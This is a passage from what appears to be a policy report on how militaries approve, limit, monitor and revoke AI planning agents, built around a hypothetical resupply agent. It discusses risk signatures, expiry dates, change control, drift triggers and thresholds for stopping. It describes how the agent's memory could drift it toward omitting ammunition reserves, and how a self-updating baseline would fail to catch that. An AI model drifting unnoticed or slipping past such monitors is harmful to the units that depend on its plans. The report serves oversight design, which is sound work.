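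| 5. No safety impact | Formats finished plans for printing | 5 | None |

This approach suits AI because it doesn't force anyone to invent a probability, and it uses a property that a headquarters can control. Staff know whether the agent can send an order, even if they can't say how often it will fail. They can also see in advance that letting it send orders would move it up the table and require more work.

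The categories fit agents imperfectly, though, because the upper ones are mostly defined by control over hardware, while an agent may cause harm entirely through documents that people trust. A resupply agent with one automatic check and one tired reader has more influence than category 4 allows, but lacks the several independent safeguards of category 3. The category should also reflect what people do in practice, since an agent has more control than its paperwork shows if the officer releases every draft out of habit.

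A further difficulty is that engineers designed the required tasks for conventional software. Analysts can read the code that connects an AI model to its tools, but they can't learn how the model plans by reading its billions of numerical settings. Green pointed out in a 2023 presentation that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. The Army's aviation and missile safety office, which certifies equipment as safe, has been adapting its own methods. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes that work and explains that risk assessment can accommodate new technologies, but that its techniques and criteria need to change.

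A joint working group that includes the Pentagon's AI office found 62 gaps in the standard. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that the group was still considering whether to recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or replacing parts of it. The most recent edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is an amendment prompted by the Defense Department's plan to reduce harm to civilians.

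### Britain's approval levels

Britain kept the term "residual risk" and uses it to decide who approves a system. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, requires every use of AI to have an ethical risk rating that combines impact and likelihood. The most serious risks go for approval to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or by exception to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Moderate and minor risks stay with the part of the ministry that runs the project. A project can therefore go to ministers even if its cost is below the thresholds that would normally send it there.

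Ethical risk is broader than the American notion of a mishap because the ministry's ethical principles include reliability and clear human responsibility as well as preventing harm. The directive explicitly covers logistics planning, among other uses. It excludes common office tools when what they produce carries little risk, so it may or may not cover a small agent that a supply sergeant builds with such a tool.

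The directive defines residual risk as the severity of a risk if the controls are "in place and working as intended". For the resupply agent, that would mean assuming that the officer catches the bad drafts an attentive reader would catch. A generous view of the safeguards lowers the risk rating, which sends the decision to a less senior official. The American rule is stricter because it requires the acceptance to cover the current risk, including the risk from any safeguards that are missing or unverified. A British approving official could get much of the same protection by asking what the rating would be if the main safeguard failed.

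When a system moves from one organisation to another, for example from developers to a headquarters, JSP 936 also requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer of the organisation giving it up to ensure that the recipient has properly established who is accountable. The recipient's own officer must then understand and accept the risk of using the system. The Australian handover rule also requires the outgoing officer to explain the risks, but the British wording emphasises the recipient's role more, since the recipient cannot properly take over a system without accepting its risk. Under a related rule, before an AI model is reused, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have enough information about its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and intended conditions of use.

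By October 2025 each of the Ministry of Defence's component organisations had nominated a senior officer, according to the ministry's report on the officers' work, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry describes their task as making sure that their organisation has the right processes, policies and escalation methods, and calls the effort "the start of a journey". This differs from answering for a particular agent, because an officer can check that the organisation has a sound procedure for transfers but is unlikely to understand every system that passes through it. The transfer rule will depend heavily on the people the officer delegates to, and on whether they are free to refuse.

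### Risks that reach no signatory

The American duty to obtain a signature applies only to known hazards. A hazard nobody has identified has no rating, and the rating determines which rank of official must accept the risk. The standard requires a systematic search for hazards, drawing on past mishaps, similar systems and the people who will use the equipment. A hazard discovered after fielding needs its own acceptance, but only once somebody has recognised the problem and described it as a hazard. The officers who see ammunition reserves disappear from the agent's drafts may spend weeks correcting them by hand, and during that time nobody owns the risk.

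Acceptance by rank also handles known gaps in the evidence poorly. A lack of tests with a large memory, for example, is not a condition that leads to a mishap. If analysts wrote it up as a hazard and guessed a probability, the guess would determine who signs, and a low guess would leave the decision with the programme manager.

Other risks are overlooked because each hazard is rated separately. Suppose an agent has twenty independent hazards, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a death during its six months of approved use. The chance that at least one causes a death is about 2%, but no single hazard's row shows that figure. The 2020 instruction requires fielding decisions to address the status of all High and Serious risks, but they need not mention Medium risks, even if there are many.

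The process also covers only risks that come from the system. Forbes notes that commanders may accept operational risks without consulting the officials who buy equipment. With an aircraft, the two kinds of risk are usually easy enough to separate. A cracked wing is a system risk, and flying low over enemy guns is an operational one. But an agent's resupply plan that leaves a battalion short of ammunition before an attack could be either. The programme manager can call it an operational matter because a commander's staff released the plan, and the commander can call it a fault in the agent.

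The person who signs for a risk may be able to do little about it. A programme manager can accept a Medium risk in the resupply agent but lack the money to fix it or the contractual right to examine the supplier's model. Seniority doesn't always help, since even an acquisition executive cannot ground an aircraft fleet.

Recent US reforms address part of this problem. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises portfolio acquisition executives the authority to move money and quickly adjust a system's features. An executive who accepts a Serious risk could then also pay to reduce it. But the reforms also make the same person more responsible for delivery. Lopez's *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, describing each executive as "the single accountable official". According to AFACPO's *Transition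 from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), these executives in the Air Force also decide whether most of their programmes may move to the next stage. The user representative is then the only person outside the acquisition chain who must agree to a Serious risk, and a Medium risk does not require the representative's agreement.

### Signing for a gap in the evidence

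One remedy is to record a gap in the evidence as a separate item, with an owner and a signature but no invented probability. The American standard already does this in one case. If a programme omits some of the work required for its software index, it must record the omission as a risk: High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment so that the appropriate official can accept the risk.

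The same approach could extend to gaps that are not on the standard's list of tasks. For the resupply agent, a rated risk and a stated gap might look like this:

| | Rated risk | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Old stock figures cause a water shortage | Nobody has tested the agent with the 4,800 plans that its memory will hold after four months |
| Worst credible outcome | Death | Death |
| Probability | Remote | None given |
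| Basis for the risk level | Severity and probability | Severity and the agent's degree of control |
| Level, assuming control category 3 | Serious | Serious |
| What would remove the entry | A design without the hazard | Tests with a full memory, or a limit on its size |

Both entries would go to an official at the level of a programme executive officer and require the user representative's agreement.

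JSP 936 takes a partly similar approach, requiring risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the life of the AI. Where uncertainty is considerable, they must understand it and communicate the resulting risks to everyone involved in the system's operation. The directive calls weaknesses in how assurance is gathered "assurance risk", such as imprecise requirements or behaviour that changes as the system adapts. If that risk is too great, the ministry must not adopt AI for the task. The directive comes closer than the American standard to making a named person responsible for residual uncertainty, but it provides no scale for rating that uncertainty.

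A sceptic could object that signing for a gap in testing doesn't reduce it and may make programmes more willing to leave it. If accepting untested behaviour takes one form and testing it takes three months, a busy programme will choose the form. Rank gives some protection at the High and Serious levels, where the manager must convince a senior official and the users. But at Medium and Low, a programme manager who decides not to pay for the analysis under index 3 also accepts the resulting risk, and the users need not concur. An institution that adopts this remedy should therefore require a second signature from outside the programme whenever the person who left the gap would otherwise be the one to accept it.

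An untested condition is worth listing only if it could plausibly change the agent's behaviour and the headquarters can do something about it, such as run a test or exclude the condition from the operating scope. The large memory meets both requirements, while a row that reads "unknown behaviour" meets neither. These requirements also answer the objection that the list of untested conditions has no end.

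Failures that nobody has imagined need a different arrangement. An institution could make the approving official responsible by default for anything within the operating scope that the table omits. Officials may reasonably protest that they cannot accept what they cannot know, and some would refuse to sign or would demand endless testing. The rule is easier to defend if it makes them responsible for responding to the failure, not for the fault itself. For example, when an officer reports that reserves are disappearing from the drafts, the approving official would have to order an investigation, warn other users and have somebody rate the new hazard. Once it is rated, the ordinary table applies, and someone more senior may have to sign. The official needs money for the investigation, access to the supplier's records and a way to receive the officer's report.

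## Approvals with limits and expiry dates

An official who signs for an untested condition takes responsibility for it, but signing doesn't change how the agent behaves. The terms of the approval, however, can keep the agent away from untested conditions, limit the harm a bad plan can do, and set a date after which the old test results no longer justify using the agent.

### A model approval for the resupply agent

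Suppose the testers let the agent keep its notes across all 600 problems, so that its memory covered 600 plans by the end. A short approval might read as follows.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafts resupply plans for fuel, water, ammunition and spare parts for units in one theatre |
| Access | Reads the stock, maintenance and transport databases. Has no access to the system that sends orders, and nobody may add tools or subagents |
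| Conditions | A logistics officer reads every draft before releasing it. The check on old stock figures is running. The agent keeps notes on its latest 600 plans only |
| Evidence | 600 planning problems in February, with no serious error found. These results count until 31 May |
| Not tested | A larger memory; deceptive data from an opponent; more than 40 plans a day |
| Owner | Major General Claire Osborne. A successor must review the evidence and sign within 14 days |
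| Term | 1 March to 31 August, but the approval ends on 31 May unless the owner has accepted new test results |
| When it ends | Staff plan by hand. During an operation the owner may extend the approval once, by up to 14 days, for fuel and water only |

The memory limit rules out a condition that the tests are known not to cover. After 15 days without the limit, the agent's memory would be larger than any tested. But the limit does not stop the agent from learning to omit ammunition reserves, because each plan without reserves adds a new note that favours omitting them from the next plan.

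An earlier expiry date reduces the number of plans that depend on the February tests, although it does not make any single plan safer. The agent will draft about 3,700 plans by 31 May, half the total for the full six months. The tests cannot rule out a serious error rate of 0.5%, which would mean about 18 serious errors by 31 May, compared with 37 over the six months.

Some of these terms are easier to enforce than others. Software permissions can block the agent from the order system at any hour, but no similar control ensures that a tired officer reads each draft carefully.

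### What happens if nobody acts

Eventually a review date will arrive that nobody has prepared for, perhaps because the testers are busy and the official is travelling. The approval must then either continue or lapse, ending without anyone having to revoke it.

If an approval continues by default, anyone who wants to change it has to make the case. An operator who thinks the drafts are getting worse must collect examples and persuade the official, probably against a programme manager who knows the agent better and can point to months without a disaster. If the approval expires by default, the programme manager has to persuade the official with new evidence. This is usually better, because the manager has a budget for tests and a contract with the supplier. The supplier also has more reason to disclose what it knows about the model if the customer would otherwise stop using it.

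Lapse has its own cost, because it sometimes takes a sound agent out of service. Let q be the probability that the agent is no longer fit for use on the review date. Let H be the harm from leaving an unfit agent in service until somebody acts, and C the cost of doing without a sound one for the same period. Lapse is the better default if

qH > (1 − q)C

If H is nine times C, for example, lapse is better whenever q is above 10%. Nobody can measure q precisely for an agent that keeps learning, but the comparison still helps. A program that only formats finished plans rarely changes and can do little harm, so its approval can reasonably continue. The resupply agent's memory changes every day, which makes old evidence a weaker guide and favours lapse. C rises as the staff lose practice at planning by hand, even if the evidence for the agent has not improved.

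The choice of default also affects how often nobody acts. People who want to keep using the agent will seldom miss a review deadline if approval would otherwise expire, but they have little reason to hurry a review that could only restrict it. The drawback of automatic expiry is that these same people supply the new evidence, so someone independent should choose the test problems.

### Security authorisations in the US government

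US federal agencies already put dates on approvals for their information systems, following the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from NIST, the government's standards agency. The senior manager who accepts a system's risk, called the authorising official, issues a written decision with the terms of use and either a termination date or a schedule of reviews. The decision may also list events that prompt an earlier review. NIST (2021) adds that the official cannot delegate the decision, and cannot also be the system's owner because that would create a conflict of interest.

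If the official refuses to authorise a system that is already running, all activity on it stops. The official can also rescind an authorisation if the owner breaks its terms, for instance by failing to monitor the system. A new authorising official must review the evidence before taking over responsibility, as under the Australian and British handover rules, but must also sign. A new official who finds the risk unacceptable may tighten the terms and leave the old authorisation in force, but may not postpone its termination date.

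An agency can remove the termination date by moving a system to ongoing authorisation, often called continuous authorisation. The system must first pass a complete review, and the agency must have a working continuous monitoring programme. The official then signs a new decision that replaces the date with a review schedule. For systems whose failure would have a moderate or high impact, someone independent must produce and analyse the monitoring data. However, NIST lets each organisation decide how formally the official must confirm that the risk is still acceptable. A lax organisation could treat silence as confirmation, so use would continue by default.

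These authorisations concern security and privacy, so the monitoring may miss the most important problems with an agent. Software could confirm every day that the resupply agent has the latest security patches and no unauthorised users, while the agent drops ammunition reserves from its plans. Continuous authorisation would protect the units only if somebody also monitored the plans' content.

The framework also allows one body of evidence to support identical copies of a system at several sites, with an official at each site accepting the local risk. Two headquarters could begin with identical resupply agents under this arrangement, but the copies would start to differ once each agent kept notes on its own plans.

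Carroll (2026) reports in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that US military programmes rarely achieve the continuous monitoring that became a formal requirement in 2014. Officials instead tend to issue authorisations for one to three years and review a system again when its authorisation expires. Carroll found no consistent government data on how long approvals take, so the study relies on documents and practitioners' accounts.

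The Pentagon is replacing this process with the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which it announced in September 2025 (MeriTalk, *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*). The construct has five phases, from design to operation, and ten principles, including automation and continuous monitoring. The Department of Defense's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, also provides for limited approval, in which the team that defends the network can connect a system only partially, isolating it and subjecting it to additional risk review.

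The detailed rules have taken longer. In February 2026 the department had not yet released its update to the framework, according to Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement* reports that in June the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said it was still overhauling the framework and expected to make changes later in the year. In August Carroll thought it was too early to assess the construct, and expected it to work best for software that runs in the cloud on platforms the military has already secured. Authorising officials have long applied the old framework in different ways, so a programme manager would be wise to ask early which rules an official is using.

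### Approving changes in advance

An approval tied to one version of a system can discourage repairs. Carroll illustrates this with a hypothetical programme manager whose newly authorised system needs updates. Significant changes may have to go back to the authorising official, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely. The manager can release the updates and risk an argument later, or leave operators without the fixes for months.

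One solution is to approve the process for making changes. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, set up an authorisation that covered its process for developing and checking software, so updates that went through this process did not each need a new authorisation.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, approves a stated range of changes to AI-enabled device software in advance. It issued draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software*, 2024). The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

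A manufacturer submits a change control plan as part of its application to sell a device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*, the plan contains the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has cleared the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours might plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner and release the new version only if it reaches a stated accuracy on a fixed set of images. The FDA would approve this change before anyone knew the new version's accuracy, because the plan would already specify the accuracy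 required.

Richard and colleagues mention such plans as an option for military agents. The difficulty is that a manufacturer releases updates one at a time, whereas the resupply agent changes with every plan it drafts, so there is no natural moment for validation. A headquarters could create one. The agent would work from a fixed memory while its new notes went into a separate copy. Every two weeks testers would examine the copy, and if it passed, it would become the working memory. A change control plan for this arrangement would have to specify:

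- which notes may enter the memory, such as travel times and rates of fuel use, and which may not, such as a preference for smaller reserves
- who chooses the test problems, how many the agent must solve, and what counts as a serious error
- how testers compare the agent with a frozen copy of the version that the official first approved
- how staff return to the previous memory and find the plans that relied on a bad note

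The frozen copy helps testers detect gradual change. If they compared each memory only with the previous one, small, acceptable differences could add up to a large one. Richard and colleagues suggest periodically giving the frozen copy a sample of the working agent's inputs to show how far the two have diverged.

Regular validation takes a lot of staff time. To support the same 0.5% bound for each new memory from fresh tests alone, the agent would need 600 clean runs every two weeks. If a logistician took ten minutes to grade each plan, that would be 100 hours of work each time and 1,300 hours over six months. With only 60 runs, the work would take ten hours, but the bound would rise to 5%. The headquarters would also lose some of the benefit of a memory, because the agent could not use what it had learned since the last update. A new model from the supplier should need a separate approval,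 because it could change how the agent handles every task.

### The counter-drone memo

Limits and expiry dates can also help an institution approve a system sooner, which Congress has been pressing the Pentagon to do. Carroll reports that section 1521 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 established mandatory timelines for security authorisations, a procedure for appealing against delays, and a duty to justify delays in writing.

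On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo that applies similar pressure to approvals of counter-drone equipment. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes the memo's main rules. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, so that operators can use the equipment while others complete the longer-term documentation. Officials must use existing evidence if another service or agency has already cleared the same component, configuration or use. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

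Under the memo, commanders should also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Every rejection must now include a signed explanation and go to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the request is neither approved nor closed, and the requester must notify the secretary's front office.

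Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. In it, he tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrections concern legal review, removing references to a deputy general counsel and sending completed reviews through the task force's legal adviser.

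There is a good case for the memo. Drones already fly over US bases without permission, so a base that waits for paperwork remains exposed. Officials who approve security authorisations have had little reason to consider that risk. According to Carroll, they may be blamed for a breach, but no mechanism holds them accountable for the effects of delay. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while critical fixes awaited authorisation. This is one person's account, but it describes a harm that a record of refusals and delays could reveal. Signed reasons also help the requester, who can fix a stated fault more easily than an unexplained one.

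The memo may make refusing harder than approving. An official who refuses must write an explanation for a task force whose job is to get counter-drone equipment into use. None of the principles that ExecutiveGov lists requires a comparable explanation for an approval, although other duties, such as accepting rated risks, still apply. An overworked official with a doubtful case may find it easier to issue an interim approval. The evidence that would have supported a refusal may then never appear, because the programme has less reason to pay for more tests once the equipment is in use.

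The memo is too recent to show which effect is stronger. An institution could reduce the danger by requiring equally detailed reasons for interim approvals and refusals. An interim approval would state what evidence is missing, who will obtain it and by when, and would lapse if the evidence was not obtained by that date. A refusal would state what evidence could change the official's mind. Someone outside both the programme and the approving office could review a sample of each.

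The memo does not cover planning agents, and the department would need to apply its rule on reusing evidence carefully if it extended the memo to them. A radar of the same design should work in much the same way at two similar bases, but a resupply agent that has spent three months at one headquarters has a different memory from its counterpart elsewhere. A second headquarters could reasonably reuse tests of the software that blocks access to the order system, but it would need its own tests of the agent's plans. Carroll found that reuse has also often failed in security authorisations. This is partly because officials cannot search one another's records and prefer different forms of evidence, and an order to reuse evidence does not by itself solve those problems.

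### Where expiry dates fail

Renewal can become routine. Carroll notes that an authorising official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. With 300 systems on one-year approvals, the official would have to decide more than one renewal every working day. Officials with this workload often lack detailed knowledge of each system and rely on familiar, complete paperwork instead of judging its security. If every renewal is granted on the basis of the original test report, approvals that are meant to lapse by default will continue indefinitely. An institution could require at least one new test result for each renewal and publish how many renewals it refuses or grants with a smaller scope. It could also give low-risk systems longer terms, leaving more time to review agents that change quickly.

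Expiry dates may also have little to do with how fast a system changes. Carroll describes authorisations that last one year because the programme has no guaranteed funding beyond that. Lack of money is a legitimate concern, since an unfunded programme cannot maintain its security, but the funding cycle is unrelated to the agent's memory. Over a year the resupply agent would draft 14,600 plans, more than 24 times the number in its tests. A headquarters could set the limit in plans instead of months, so that busy periods bring the review forward. An approval also needs to specify events that reopen it, because neither kind of limit helps if the supplier replaces the model the day after a renewal.

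The most dangerous failure is an approval that lapses during an operation. If the agent's approval ends on the third day of an offensive, the staff must draft 40 plans a day by hand, and units that had no part in the missed renewal may go short of fuel. An official who foresees this will be tempted to renew without reading the evidence. A programme manager could exploit this by delivering poor test results so late that refusal is no longer practical.

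The model approval allows one extension of up to 14 days for fuel and water. This would keep some help available without becoming a renewal, but only if the limit is firm, because a busy headquarters can almost always cite an operation under way as a reason to extend again. The headquarters should also hold the review at least a month before the approval ends, while the official can still refuse renewal and the staff have time to practise planning without the agent.

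## Signals that reopen an approval, and when to act on them

The resupply agent could become unsafe weeks before its approval expires. The approval can therefore list triggers, which are events or measurements, set in advance, that reopen the approval or change the operating scope.

### Kinds of trigger

The most obvious trigger is an incident, such as a draft that pairs a weapon with the wrong ammunition. The approval has to define what counts as an incident. If it counts only bad plans that reach a unit, and an attentive officer rejects every bad draft, no incidents will be recorded even if the agent gets worse. Counting rejected drafts as well gives an earlier warning.

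A declared change is one that somebody announces, such as a new version of the supplier's model or an extra tool. An approval can easily list such changes as reasons to reopen it, and established testing already relies on them. Richard and colleagues cite a proposed rule that a change to any member of a team of agents reopens the whole team's approval, because agents that are safe separately may not be safe together.

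Changes to the data that a system reads are easier to miss. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, lists changes in technology, patients and behaviour that can make a medical model unreliable. The letter's supplement describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. The model suddenly became less accurate because new data management software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. A maintenance depot could likewise make the resupply agent less accurate by starting to list trucks awaiting inspection as available. The depot would have no reason to tell the headquarters unless asked. An approval should therefore name the databases that the agent reads, and the headquarters should ask the managers of those databases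 to announce changes.

A new mission or opponent can make old tests irrelevant even if the agent and its databases stay the same. The commander's staff will usually know about the change first. People can argue over what counts as new, so the trigger for reopening an approval should be an event that staff can recognise, such as the start of combat or an intelligence report that an opponent has gained access to a stock database.

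Measured drift is a lasting departure from the agent's baseline behaviour. It can reveal a change that nobody announced, such as the agent omitting ammunition reserves more and more often. It also takes the most work, because somebody must first establish how the agent normally behaves. Richard and colleagues found that organisations are better at monitoring the data entering an AI system than at monitoring an agent's behaviour.

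### Fixed and moving baselines

Repeated runs of the same problems provide a baseline for how much the agent's plans normally vary. Suppose testers run a typical day's 40 problems many times and find that the plans include an average ammunition reserve of 20%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points in the daily average. The headquarters sets an alarm for any day on which the average is 19.1% or lower, which is at least three standard deviations below the baseline. If the daily averages follow a normal distribution, an unchanged agent will set off a false alarm about once in two years. But if the headquarters monitors 20 independent measures this way, it can expect one about every five weeks.

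Now suppose the agent's notes lead it to cut the reserve by 0.05 points a day. With the fixed baseline, the average reaches the alarm level on day 18. Some monitoring software instead updates its baseline as new data arrive. If the baseline is the average of the previous 14 days, each day's reserve will be only about 0.4 points below it, which is too little to set off the alarm. After four months the reserve will have fallen to 14% with no alarm.

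Richard and colleagues warn that a self-updating baseline can adjust to a slow decline and so fail to detect it. They recommend using it to detect sudden changes and pairing it with a validated, fixed reference. In one study they cite, though, self-updating monitors detected several kinds of abnormal behaviour faster than fixed limits did.

A slow decline in a model's performance can be hard for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examines a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. Researchers trained it on records from 2008 to 2010 and then applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 with sepsis and 89 without, it would miss one more case and wrongly flag seven more patients than it would have in the earlier period.

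A fixed baseline has a different weakness, because the agent may have good reason to change its plans. If trucks become scarce, for example, it should perhaps carry less ammunition in reserve. Comparing the working agent with the frozen copy of the approved agent helps show whether the agent or its circumstances changed. If both cut the reserve when given the same inputs, the truck shortage is probably the cause, but if only the working agent does, something in its memory is probably responsible.

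The two versions can differ without the working agent being wrong. For example, it may have adjusted to a bridge closure while the frozen copy keeps sending trucks over the bridge. Both versions can also be unsafe when they agree, because they share any faults the agent had when it was approved and may both be unsuited to new conditions.

### The Michigan sepsis alert

In 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital was using a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn staff of possible sepsis. The COVID-19 pandemic changed the hospital's patients, and with them the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the model began to produce spurious alerts. Nobody had altered the model, so a frozen copy could not have revealed the problem.

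Nurses reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI, which one of the letter's authors chairs, switched the model off in April 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) dates this to between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. It calls this a pause, but Finlayson and colleagues also write of decommissioning, so it is unclear whether the committee meant to suspend the model or revoke its approval.

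Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's, in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

An automatic trigger would have worked better if it were based on the share of patients who set off an alert rather than the total number of alerts. Two weeks after the first case, the share had already risen to 15%, while the total was only about 9% above its earlier level because the hospitals had fewer patients.

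The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from its figures whether the alerts had become less reliable or only more numerous. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, leaving sicker patients on the wards, and even a sound model would have flagged more of them. The committee still had good reason to act on the nurses' reports. Too many alerts, even accurate ones, can distract busy staff, who may start to ignore them.

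Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for clinicians to report concerns and acknowledge each report. The officers who read the resupply agent's drafts need a similar way to report concerns, because they may notice that the plans no longer suit the war before any monitor detects it.

### Nuclear plants and rules fixed in advance

The Michigan committee had to judge the signal during a pandemic, but US nuclear plants settle many such questions before anything goes wrong. The federal rule in eCFR's *Technical specifications* requires plants to have limiting conditions for operation, the lowest levels of equipment performance at which they can run safely. If a plant fails to meet one, its operating company must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action permitted by the plant's specifications.

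In one example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a pump stops working and staff have seven days to restore it. If they fail, they must bring the reactor to hot standby within six hours and to cold shutdown within 36 hours, both counted from the end of the seven days. In hot standby, the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot.

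The rule contains a condition, a time limit and a required action. The seven days make sense because plants have spare safety equipment. As the NRC explained in 1980, a plant that loses its spare must move to a safe condition within a specified time, because one more failure could then remove all the protection.

The standard specifications also settle details that people might otherwise dispute in the middle of a fault:

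- The time limit normally starts when a senior licensed operator on shift determines that the plant no longer meets the condition.
- If a second pump fails, a stricter rule applies. Repairing one of the pumps does not restart the seven days, although staff may gain up to 24 hours.
- When a measuring channel fails, staff may have a choice between repeating a specified check every eight hours and cutting the reactor to half power. Cutting power is a form of narrowing.
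- Staff could move between several faults so that no single time limit ever expired. The NRC therefore requires plants to cap the total time.

Some specifications also cover circumstances they don't list. In one plant's version, published by the NRC, a unit in such circumstances must immediately proceed to hot shutdown and reach cold shutdown within the next 36 hours, unless staff can return it to a permitted condition. Exceeding a safety limit is more serious, and under the federal rule, only the Commission may then authorise a restart.

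A headquarters could write similar rules for the resupply agent.

| Condition | Required action and time limit | If staff miss the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The check on old stock figures fails | A second officer reads every draft from now on, and developers repair the check within three days | All drafting stops |
| The supplier releases a new model | The agent stays on the old model until the new one passes the tests | If the old model becomes unavailable first, all drafting stops |
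| The average ammunition reserve falls 0.9 points below the frozen copy's | Developers find the cause within two days | The agent stops planning ammunition |
| An opponent may have altered a stock database | Staff confirm the figures with the depots within six hours | The agent stops planning the supplies that the database covers |
| An officer has another reason to think the agent unsafe | The risk owner reviews the report within 24 hours | All drafting stops |

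The last row protects the units when a problem fits none of the other rows. Without it, people could leave an officer's report unresolved indefinitely while they debated which rule applied.

The comparison with nuclear plants is limited because engineers can specify how much water a pump must deliver and measure whether it does, but nobody knows how far an agent's ammunition reserves may fall before its plans become dangerous. The 0.9 points in the table come from the agent's ordinary variation, so they show when its behaviour has probably changed, but not whether the change matters.

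### How much doubt justifies acting

The right threshold depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Let p now be the probability that the agent is unsound, meaning unfit for its current operating scope. This differs from the error rate per plan, which the rule of three can bound.

Suppose stopping a sound agent causes a loss of 1 unit and continuing with an unsound one causes a loss of 9. Narrowing the agent's use gives up 20% of its benefit and prevents 80% of the harm, so the loss is 0.2 if the agent is sound and 1.8 if it is unsound. Continuing with a sound agent or stopping an unsound one causes no loss.

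| Choice | Expected cost | At p = 1% | At p = 10% | At p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9p | 0.09 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| Narrow | 0.2(1 − p) + 1.8p | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Stop | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Continuing costs less than narrowing if

9p < 0.2(1 − p) + 1.8p

which holds when p is below 0.2/7.4, or 2.7%. Narrowing costs less than stopping if

0.2(1 − p) + 1.8p < 1 − p

which holds when p is below 0.8/2.6, or 31%. The headquarters should therefore continue below 2.7%, narrow between 2.7% and 31%, and stop above 31%.

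If the headquarters could only continue or stop, the dividing line would be 10%. Being able to narrow the agent's use justifies acting much earlier, while the agent is still very probably sound, because narrowing disrupts little. It also makes a complete stop unnecessary in many doubtful cases. A headquarters that wants this option must prepare for it, for instance by making sure the agent can plan fuel without planning ammunition.

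The example assumes that stopping an unsound agent does no harm, which is not always true. The NRC once compared shutting down a reactor that had lost safety equipment with keeping it running. Which option was safer depended on how likely the shutdown was to interrupt the feedwater supply, because the reactor would then need the kind of emergency equipment that had failed. Halting the resupply agent during an offensive could also do harm, because staff would have to take over its work in a hurry. If the handover does 0.3 units of harm whether or not the agent is sound, the threshold for stopping rises from 31% to 42%. The threshold for narrowing stays at 2.7% if narrowing needs no handover.

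### The costs that the decision-maker feels

Suppose an official feels the full loss from stopping the agent but only a third of the harm from continuing with an unsound one, perhaps because the units that would run short belong to another command. The official then weighs the harm at 3 instead of 9, and the two thresholds move to 7.7% and 57%.

When p is 5%, this official lets the agent continue, though narrowing its use would be better for everyone taken together. When p is 40%, the official narrows its use, though stopping the agent would be better. The official may have read the evidence correctly and acted in good faith both times.

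An independent safety body might have the opposite bias if it felt all the harm from an unsound agent but only a third of the loss from stopping a sound one. It would narrow the agent's use at 0.9% and stop it at 13%, so units could lose a useful planner because of weak evidence.

The thresholds depend only on the ratio of the harm to the lost benefit, so someone who feels a third of each makes the same decisions as someone who feels both in full. The power to decide should therefore go to someone who answers for the two in roughly their true proportion. Seniority and technical knowledge do not guarantee this. A programme manager may understand the agent best but feel a delay far more keenly than an ammunition shortage in a distant battalion.

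If nobody has the right balance of incentives, the institution can ask people who know the agent to estimate p, and a separate group that includes both the agent's users and the units at risk to set the thresholds beforehand. A manager who cannot move the threshold can still understate p, so someone outside the programme should check the estimate, or the rule should depend on a measurement that the manager does not control.

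### Turning an alarm into a probability

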